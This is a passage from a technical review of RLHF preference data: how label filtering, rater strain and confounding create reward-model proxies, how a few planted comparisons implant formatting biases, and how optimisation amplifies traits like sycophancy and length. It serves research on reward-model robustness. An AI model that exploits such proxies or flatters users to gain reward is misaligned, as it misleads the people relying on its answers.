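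Their model of the effect is simple. If a share f of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, then the recorded probability is

p + f · δ.

Suppose raters would otherwise split evenly between a comforting response and an alternative, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The comforting response then wins 53% of comparisons and gains 0.12 in reward. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of labels come from raters under strain or how much strain changes their choices.

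Shared working conditions would also make the shift hard to notice. If raters work in equal groups of n and their errors have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent labels falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labels from a thousand raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% win rate then rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, more than twice the three-point shift a developer would be trying to detect.

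Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating responses should rise with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- The comforting style should appear in a model's answers mainly on prompts about distress, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models should offer much more validation relative to practical advice when a user is distressed.
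- On prompts where safety rules and emotional support conflict, affected models should be more likely to offer support than to give a standard refusal.

Only the exposure prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires companies' private records. Even with those records, raters who stay after months of distressing work may differ from those who quit, a problem also found in studies of workers' health. The other four predictions concern finished models, and a company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately training its chatbot to be warm towards distressed users.

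The authors also outline an audit using 200 prompts and a pilot on three successive versions of one open model. They present the pilot as a test of whether their measures of style work, and say it can't identify the cause of any difference. An experiment that randomly varied the order and amount of distressing material would be a much stronger test, although it would need ethical safeguards. Existing records would weaken the hypothesis if they showed no drift in raters' choices within sessions, or if any drift disappeared after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines.

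### Errors and real preferences

Some choices that look like errors may reflect the rater's preferences. A rater may like a long answer because it seems generous, or a warm one because they wanted warmth. Correcting these choices would replace the rater's taste with the developer's.

Whether a choice counts as an error depends partly on the rater's role. In Coyne's terms, a rater who extends the designers' judgement is wrong whenever the designers would have chosen differently. A rater with authority is wrong only if the recorded choice differs from their own, for example because they misclicked or misread. The judges in the study by Min and colleagues could therefore show that an original label was wrong about accuracy, but not that it misrepresented what the original rater liked. Coyne says the rater's role should determine, among other things, how instructions are worded and how labels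 are checked.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose treating a choice as a real preference to the extent that it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as the passage of time, a new wording or a different order. They accept that an unstable choice can still be informative. Someone who picks the same answer in 75% of settings has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. But a choice may also vary with something the reward model shouldn't learn, like the order of presentation, or may reflect no preference at all.

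Consistent choices don't show that raters understand the instructions the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently for years. Because each rater's preference is stable, repeating comparisons would not reveal the difference, but interviews about how raters understand the instructions would.

People's accounts of individual choices are less dependable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. Asking annotators to confirm a label may therefore fail to catch a wrong click. Hiding the original label and asking again is safer.

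A developer could test whether a rater's choice was a mistake or a real preference by showing the answers again with new information. Suppose a rater chose a long answer with a false statement near the end over a short one. The developer shows the same rater both answers again, with the false statement marked and the earlier choice hidden. If the rater now picks the short answer, the original label was probably a mistake caused by incomplete reading. If the rater picks the long one again, the developer can then compare it with a version that has the same content but less padding. A rater who still prefers the padded version, in either position on the screen, probably likes length.

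## Which labels are kept

Developers usually delete some comparisons after raters have labeled them. They may drop ties, weak preferences, pairs that divided the raters, or all the work of a rater who was unusually fast or often disagreed with the others. Many developers also combine public datasets and remove comparisons whose labels conflict with the output of an existing reward model or AI judge. Most of these rules depend on how people chose, so they can change the learned reward in ways that filtering by prompt or response alone would not.

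### The rules of some documented datasets

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give unusually detailed rules for an open dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also declare that neither response was valid, and the researchers excluded those votes. The researchers then did the following:

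1. They kept the three votes closest to one another and rounded their average to a whole number.
2. They dropped the pair if those three votes spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs.
3. They dropped the pair if the rounded average was zero, which removed 22% of the rest.

After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained, about 70% of the total. Suppose five people vote 3, 2, −2, −3 and −3, where negative votes favor the first response. The three closest votes are −2, −3 and −3, so the dataset records that the first response is much better, although two of the five preferred the second.

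The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the second step and to 0.878 after the third. They take the increase as a sign of reliability, but deleting the votes that disagree raises agreement whatever the quality of the votes. Such a check can be circular. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, the recorded preferences agreed 100% of the time with the votes that had produced them. A fairer test would be to withhold one annotator's vote and check whether the other votes predict it.

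*HelpSteer3-Preference* has nearly the same rules and attributes large disagreements to tasks that were "overly subjective" or to raters missing something. Nvidia published the pairs whose votes averaged zero but did not train on them. Votes cluster around zero in the multilingual part, and around a clear preference for one response or the other in the general, science and programming parts, so dropping the zeros removes a larger share of the multilingual data. A different company supplied the multilingual raters, and the difference may come from how it trained them or from easier prompts.

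*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic excluded ties and the weakest available preferences from HH-RLHF, then gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight. Dropping weak preferences biases the labels unless they are equally common on both sides. Suppose 100 people split evenly between a long and a short answer, but 30% of those who prefer the long one do so weakly, compared with 50% of those who prefer the short one. Dropping the weak preferences leaves 35 votes for the long answer and 25 for the short one, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fit to these votes would wrongly score the long answer ln(35/25) ≈ 0.34 higher.

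Instructions can create this kind of imbalance. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference tell raters to choose the shorter answer when two are otherwise tied, and to mark it as slightly better. A developer who dropped the slight preferences from that dataset would remove many labels that favor the shorter answer.

Some rules for filtering raters measure quality more directly than others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. An attention check has a known answer, so failing one is good evidence of carelessness. Speed and disagreement are weaker evidence. A fast rater may be an expert or someone who likes short answers. In Community Alignment, 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists, and a rule that removes raters who often disagree with the majority would tend to exclude them even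 if they read carefully.

### What a unanimity rule does to the reward

Suppose three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If a share p of people prefer response a and the votes are independent, then

P(pair kept) = p³ + (1 − p)³

P(a wins | kept) = p³ / [ p³ + (1 − p)³ ].

| People who prefer a | Pairs kept | Recorded share for a | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds |
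|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 44% | 96% | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 6.59 |

The recorded odds are the cube of the true odds, so the rule triples every log-odds. In the earlier formula for selection on the choice, ln(s1/s0) is twice the true log-odds, because a vote for a is kept only if two other people also choose a.

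If all raters share one reward function and their labels differ only by chance, every reward gap triples and the order of the responses stays the same. The larger gaps still affect policy training. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the original model, and tripling the reward has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third. Training then pushes the policy harder toward responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A developer can rescale the rewards, but this is harder if only part of the data went through the filter.

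The rule also changes the mix of topics. Suppose a dataset has 500 pairs about programming that split people 90/10 and 500 about politics that split them 60/40. The developer keeps about 365 of the programming pairs and 140 of the politics pairs, so politics falls from 50% to 28% of the data.

When people's tastes differ, keeping only unanimous labels can even change the order of the responses' fitted rewards. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A, B's fitted reward was 0.31 above A's with all pairs equally common. The unanimity rule keeps every B–C pair but only 28% of the pairs involving A, and A wins 77% of those. After refitting, A's reward is 0.33 above B's. People's preferences are the same, but the 40% who rank A last now account for only 23% of the recorded choices between A and B.

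A developer who filters the test set in the same way will also overestimate the reward model's accuracy. In the mixture of programming and politics, a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches 75% of individual votes, but it is right 94% of the time on the unanimous pairs.

### Discarding responses that have nothing to recommend them

Suppose that half of all responses are correct, half are polished, and the two qualities are independent. A developer discards the responses that have neither. Of those that remain, a third are both correct and polished, a third are only correct, and a third are only polished. All of the remaining unpolished responses are correct, but only half of the polished ones are, and the correlation between the two qualities has gone from zero to −0.5. Being kept is a collider here, because either quality is enough for a response to be kept.

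If raters care only about correctness and choose at random when two responses are equally correct, unpolished responses win 75% of their comparisons with polished ones. A reward model that can detect polish but not correctness therefore penalizes polish by 1.10. Without the filter, each kind of response would win half of these comparisons and there would be no penalty.

The filter can also hide a real preference. Suppose raters value polish at 1 and correctness at 2. A polished response beats an unpolished one 73% of the time if both are correct, and 27% of the time if only the polished one is wrong. After filtering, these two cases are equally common, so polished responses win half the time overall and the reward model gives polish no reward.

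Polish does predict mistakes among the responses that passed the filter, so testing the reward model on similarly filtered data will not reveal a problem. The penalty for polish becomes wrong when the reward model scores the policy's responses, which are unfiltered and include some that are both wrong and unpolished.

The closest documented rule is milder and comes from HelpSteer3-Preference, where the researchers removed a pair if even one rater said that neither response was valid. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of saying so, this removes 27% of pairs with three raters and 41% with five. The rule applies to pairs rather than single responses, so if raters use the option when both responses are wrong, the remaining pairs don't favour unpolished responses in this example. But the reward model is then rarely trained on two wrong answers side by side, so it learns little about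 which is less bad. This matters on hard prompts, where all of the policy's answers may be wrong.

### Evidence that clear comparisons train better reward models

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to measure the size of the reward gap in each training pair. They then trained new reward models, some on the pairs with the largest gaps and others on random subsets of the same size. They used each new reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the ones that raters had chosen in the test data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer for the best subset of each kind.

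| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large gaps | Share of large-gap pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The researchers tested the reward models on 1,000 pairs drawn at random from HH-RLHF's test data. They did not filter these pairs by gap, although the rule against weak preferences had presumably shaped the test data too. The models trained on large gaps were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets, but they gave a higher average probability to the response the rater had chosen. The filter therefore made the reward models more confident without making them better at ranking, and some of the policies' improvement may come from larger rewards having a stronger effect on training.

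The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues evaluated 512 prompts and, after seeing the results, reported the share of pairs that worked best for each model. With Mistral, a random 60% of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which suggests how much the results vary by chance. The smallest model's 5-point gain is about that size, but the gains of around 10 points for the other two are harder to attribute to chance. Performance tended to fall when the researchers kept fewer than about half of the pairs. They suspect the reward model then learns an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

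An earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used a less independent test. The researchers had ten reward models score every training pair in HH-RLHF and averaged how much higher they scored the response the rater chose. For about a quarter of the pairs, the other response had the higher average score. The researchers then divided the pairs into tenths by the average gap and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did no better than guessing. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, and the researchers found that a model trained on it learned surface patterns.

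GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set for these experiments. Among the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, GPT-4's labels matched only 16% of the original ones. A reward model trained on the kind of labels that differ from GPT-4's will do badly on a test that GPT-4 has corrected, whether or not the original raters made mistakes.

The largest cleaning project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has stronger tests. It gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million, mainly those whose labels agreed with reward models trained partly on human-checked data. AI judges decided many of the remaining cases. In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding cleaned pairs brought steady gains. On one of seven outside benchmarks, which uses real people's preferences,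 the project's eight-billion-parameter model scored 77%, compared with 64% for the best earlier open reward models in the comparison.

How people checked the labels made a large difference. The original reward model had an average score of 71.0. Checking raised the score by 0.4 points when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI tools and written criteria for each pair. In a related experiment, filtering with AI judges alone added 0.1 points. The filter could well remove contested preferences, because labels from people whose tastes differ from the checkers' count as mistakes. Most of the benchmarks use questions with agreed answers, so their scores would barely reflect this loss.

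Removing random label errors may do little for accuracy, as the earlier calculation suggests. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets at random. Most of the reward models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, though one kept only 79%, and the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Removing such errors should therefore mainly restore the models' confidence, which fits what Lin and colleagues found.

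Researchers disagree about what to do with close pairs, and most of the evidence comes from direct preference optimization. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on a selected half of the pairs, leaving out those too difficult for the model, beat several standard methods. Flipping the labels of suspect pairs barely helped, so many difficult pairs are probably not mislabeled. Larger models also gained more from difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found that training on pairs with large gaps produced better policies, but it argues for keeping the close pairs and training on them differently. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead proposes keeping only the pairs with small gaps.

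Theory partly explains these conflicting recommendations. Pukdee and colleagues prove that large gaps between paired responses and the connectivity described earlier both make a reward easier to learn. Dropping close pairs increases the average gap, but it can also remove the comparisons that connect one kind of response to another.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 74% of the other 46 cases. The researchers then tested AI models only on pairs where one response was rated "much better". These labels are more reliable, but the results do not show how well the models handle weaker preferences.

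There is also good evidence that much disagreement reflects taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind HelpSteer2, including those on pairs its developers had dropped, and behind MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. Raters preferred different responses in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and linked over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as style or an unclear prompt. Length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample, and errors in 24% and 14%. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, so these shares are approximate.

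Keeping every vote is not enough for a reward model to recognise contested pairs. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a standard reward model trained on majority verdicts gave the favoured response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for one trained on all the votes. But for both models, using a small reward gap to identify disagreement worked slightly worse than chance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that predicts an average reward for each response and a variance, which represents how much people differ about it. The training data include ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, this model ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one 62% of the time, against 44% for the standard model trained on all votes. Its ability to detect disagreement is modest, but it picked the preferred response about as often as the standard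 models did.

Another approach is to train several reward models so that the share preferring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares such a group with a single model that always prefers the majority's choice. When people split 60/40 over a pair of responses, the single model has a squared error of at least 0.16, while a group of ten has no error if six of its models prefer the more popular response.

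Developers can also weight preferences by strength instead of discarding the weak ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the recorded strength, which raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench benchmark from 91.5 to 92.7. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators as a signal of strength. However, weighting has the same weakness as dropping. If people who like long answers express their preferences more strongly than people who like short ones, the reward model will overvalue length.

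Even researchers who want to keep disagreement in training data may remove it from tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving contested prompts out of general benchmarks that use an AI judge, because the judge picks a winner even when people disagree. In one benchmark, they found 21 prompts where the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Removing such prompts makes the benchmark a fairer measure of general ability, but it then can't show how a model handles contested requests. Reward models may well be weaker on those requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.25 between one reward model's scores and people's scores across 500 pairs, which fell to about 0.1 among the more disputed pairs. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect, since average scores vary less when people are divided.

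A developer needs to know why people disagreed about a pair before deciding whether to drop it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding, or giving less weight to, raters who contradict themselves and questions on which most raters are inconsistent. Dropping a question loses little if people contradict themselves on it, but much more if they hold steady views that differ from one another's. The rules for HelpSteer2-Preference cannot distinguish these cases because they are based only on how far apart different people's votes are.

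## Which patterns become proxies, and how training amplifies them

Chosen responses may be longer than rejected ones, contain more lists or come more often from one company's model. Selection, confounding and rater errors can all create such differences, but only some of these differences become proxies. A feature is more likely to become a proxy if it varies within pairs, predicts the recorded choice, is easier for the reward model to detect than the quality it stands for, and has few comparisons that contradict it. Experiments on reward models support all of these conditions except ease of detection, which researchers have studied mostly in other kinds of model. How much a policy then amplifies the proxy depends on the size of the reward and on how often the policy already shows the feature.

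### How a feature that nobody values earns reward

When accurate answers tend to be longer, as in the earlier example, length can predict people's choices even if they choose only for accuracy. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed what direct preference optimization learns from such data, using a simplified policy that depends on a weighted sum of features. A feature like length can gain weight because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with qualities people care about and so shares some of their predictive power. Both effects come from the distribution of the comparisons, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove them. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) add that this happens even when the data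 contain no wrong labels.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that training picks up the average difference between chosen and rejected responses from its first step. When all weights are zero, the usual loss moves each weight in proportion to the average gap in its feature, whatever caused the gap. Later steps can undo this if accuracy fully explains the choices, in line with the earlier result about unlimited data, but the reward model must be able to detect accuracy from the text.

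Suppose it can do so only imperfectly. Let the accuracy gap and the length gap within pairs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and let the reward model see the accuracy gap with random noise added. The best linear prediction of the true accuracy gap then has these weights:

| Share of variation in the accuracy reading that is real | Weight on the accuracy reading | Weight on length |
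|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Length gains weight in this example even though nobody cares about it and the weights are calculated for unlimited data. This happens because length carries information about accuracy that the noisy reading misses. Epidemiologists call the same problem residual confounding. If a study records smoking inaccurately, carrying matches will still appear to cause some lung cancer after the researchers adjust for smoking.

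Research on other models suggests that neural networks also learn easily detected features sooner. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that a shortcut outpaces the real feature early in training if

(strength of the shortcut) · (2α − 1) > strength of the real feature,

where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. A shortcut that agrees 90% of the time needs to be only 1.25 times as strong as the real feature, but one that agrees 60% of the time must be five times as strong. The inequality combines ease of detection with the scarcity of counterexamples.

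In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), researchers added a pixel that revealed the label to images of handwritten digits. A standard training method did well when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright enough to dominate. More data can sometimes help with this kind of shortcut. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026), a network switches from a simple feature to a complex one once it has enough examples for the better predictions to justify the extra complexity. Neither study used reward models, and the accuracy of a long answer is much harder to define than the identity of a digit.

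### Planting a bias in the data

The strongest evidence that patterns in comparisons cause proxies comes from experiments in which researchers add the patterns themselves. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose quality scores differed clearly. They deleted the samples that contained bold text or lists to make a baseline, then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in format and labelled the formatted one as preferred.

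They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs per format, again differing only in formatting. A reward model that ignored format would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
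| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 comparisons. The planted pairs were the reward model's only direct evidence about bold text, and the bold response won all of them, which helps explain why so few had such a large effect. In an ordinary dataset, the plain response would win some of these comparisons. Even a few pairs that differ in a feature can therefore strongly influence a reward model if the choices among them are one-sided.

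The baseline result for lists, 51%, also supports the first condition. When no pairs differed in whether they contained a list, the reward model learned almost no preference for or against lists. The baseline preference for bold text was slightly stronger, perhaps because of something in the underlying language model.

The planted pairs affected preferences for the two formats differently. The smallest amount raised the preference for lists by 20.5 points but the preference for bold text by only 3.5. At 0.7%, bold text had overtaken lists, and Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to dominate when they planted equal amounts of both. So reward models learn some features more readily than others, but this experiment can't establish that ease of detection is the reason.

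GPT-4, rather than people, provided the original labels. The researchers also made both the planted pairs and the test pairs by stripping the formatting from a formatted response, so the reward models might have learned partly to recognise stripped text. But policies trained with these reward models produced more of the planted formats, which suggests that most of the learned preference was for the formats themselves.

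The earlier UltraFeedback experiment supports the condition about counterexamples, since reward models trained on fewer conflicts between truthfulness and instruction following handled such conflicts worse.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out which proxies existing reward models have learned by changing one feature of a response and seeing how the score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because GPT-4o had edited both versions, traces of the editing should not explain a difference in score. Three people compared each pair, and four reward models trained on the public Skywork dataset scored both versions.

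| Feature | How often reward models preferred the version with more of it | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Reward models favoured length, jargon and vagueness more than people did, but not structure or sycophancy. General-purpose language models acting as judges did favour sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic answer around 75% to 85% of the time. Structure has the highest figure in the table but is the least worrying pattern, because people liked structured answers as much as the reward models did.

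The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on over half of the jargon pairs because they had failed to learn that people dislike unnecessary jargon, not because they had learned to prefer it. They chose the technical version 47.5% of the time, and a model that ignored jargon would choose it about half the time. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, the expected rate of disagreement would be 49%.

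Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary data, so raters could slightly prefer responses with jargon while disliking the jargon itself. In the edited pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, averaged across the five features.

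With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage for people has a margin of error of up to 10 points. People also disagreed with each other, especially about length. The authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed specialist knowledge. The edits may have changed more than the intended feature. For example, adding words without substance can also make an answer harder to read.

The same study tested the effect of training reward models on counterexamples. The researchers took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 comparisons for each feature. The preference for the edited version fell by 30 points for vagueness, 26 for jargon, 15 for length, 10 for structure and 8 for sycophancy, though the last two changes could be due to chance. The reward models were already finished and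 the fine-tuning used little other data, so mixing the same number of counterexamples into the original data might have had less effect.

In a similar experiment in *RewardExplainer* (2026), reward models fine-tuned on targeted counterexamples did better on two tests of bias than reward models fine-tuned on an equal amount of general preference data. The improvement therefore came from training on comparisons that contradicted the bias, not merely from additional training.

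### Correlations in existing data

Concern about proxies in reward models began with simpler evidence. In 2022, Tien and colleagues studied causal confusion, in which a reward model fits people's choices but relies on features that didn't cause them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites their work for the point that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. Soon after the 2022 study, Singhal and colleagues found that response length was correlated with the labels in preference datasets, but a correlation can't show whether people like longer responses or only something that accompanies length.

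Correlations can still help developers find possible proxies. Zhang and colleagues counted several features in a collection of 700,000 comparisons. Separately, they tested a reward model trained on that collection, using pairs of responses that differed in only one feature.

| Feature | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses | How often the reward model preferred the version with the feature |
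|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrases | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

The reward model favoured the four features that were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and disfavoured the two that were less common. The size of the imbalance predicted the strength of the preference less reliably. Bold text and lists were both about 1.4 times as common in chosen responses, but the reward model favoured bold text far more strongly.

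The learned reward doesn't always match even the direction of a pattern in the dataset. Zephyr is a chatbot that was trained on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization, and its implied reward can be calculated from how training changed it. Of the same six features, only links and affirmative phrases moved this reward in the direction the dataset would suggest. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in chosen responses, but Zephyr's implied reward favoured them 72% of the time.

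Reward model benchmarks also contain regularities. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that predict which response is preferred. In the safety section, one kind of apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred response. The search didn't use a reward model, so it doesn't show that any has learned to rely on apologies, though one that did would score well on those questions.

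### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so some of its preferences may predate the feedback. This is the main alternative to the view that proxies come from how developers collect comparisons.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every entry in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

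Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The test used lists of words that psychologists had classified. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, before preference training.

The researchers then varied the starting model and the feedback separately. They trained reward models from one Llama model and one Gemma model with identical settings, using about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another collection. The source of the comparisons made little difference. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first but stopped changing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed.

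More feedback shrank the difference between Llama and Gemma, which was small after roughly 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A clear gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may also have preserved its preferences.

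*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect on full responses. Reward models ranked text from their own base model or a related model slightly higher than other reward models did. The preference data also affected the rankings, but the base model's influence remained after the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

Both explanations have experimental support. The planted-bias study created a strong preference by changing under 1% of the data while keeping the base model fixed. Christian and colleagues found that the reward also changed when they trained different base models on the same data. Both results may hold because feedback only teaches a reward model about features that differ within a pair. Few ordinary comparisons contrast freedom with love, so the data provide little signal for changing the base model's preference between them. Comparisons between a list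 and a paragraph are much more common, so feedback can more easily override an inherited preference for lists.

If this is right, selective collection can leave an inherited preference in place as well as create a new one. The survey behind Community Alignment found that most models' answers lean towards the same values, so answers rarely differ in values unless developers seek out those differences. But the evidence on inherited values comes mainly from one-word answers, and nobody has measured how much of a typical reward model's behaviour comes from inherited preferences and how much from the feedback collected.

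### What optimisation does to a trait

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens to a trait when a policy trains against a fixed reward. The policy maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(policy, base policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, its starting point. The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for moving. If the policy could take any form, the solution would be

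π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Optimisation therefore reweights the responses that the base policy already gives, favouring those with high rewards.

Let g be 1 if a response has a trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and 0 otherwise. The covariance theorem states that

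change in the trait's frequency = Cov( g, e^(β·r) ) / Z,

with the covariance calculated over the base policy's responses. The trait becomes more common if responses that have it tend to carry larger weights e^(β·r), and less common if they tend to carry smaller ones.

In the simplest case, the trait adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward, and responses with and without it are otherwise equally good. The log-odds of the trait appearing then rise by β·Δ. The table shows the results for Δ = 1.

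| Frequency in the base policy | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects on behaviour, even when the reward model ranks most pairs correctly. The false length bonus of 0.41 from the earlier examples changes the ranking of two responses only when people are closely divided. But if half of the base policy's answers are long, the same bonus raises their share to 60% at strength 1, 88% at strength 5 and 98% at strength 10.

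Developers often set β high. Zhang and colleagues started one training run with a penalty of 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 100. Real policies don't move as far as the formula implies, because training stops well before the optimum. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

In this idealised setting, training cannot amplify a trait that the base policy never shows, since any multiple of zero is zero, but it can amplify a very rare one. If one response in a million has the trait, the formula gives a share of 77% at strength 15. An actual training run could reach that figure only if the policy happened to produce such a response, or one similar enough to lead the policy to it. A real policy may also develop behaviour that the base policy never showed, because each training step changes a network that produces all of the policy's responses.

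### Average rewards, extreme rewards and accompanying traits

When optimisation is weak, the covariance theorem reduces to a comparison of averages. If a share p of the base policy's responses have the trait, then

change in frequency ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Under weak optimisation, the trait spreads if responses that have it receive higher reward on average. This is the mean-gap condition. The term p(1 − p) is small when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the trait. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a policy that is sure of a fact and states it whatever the user believes.

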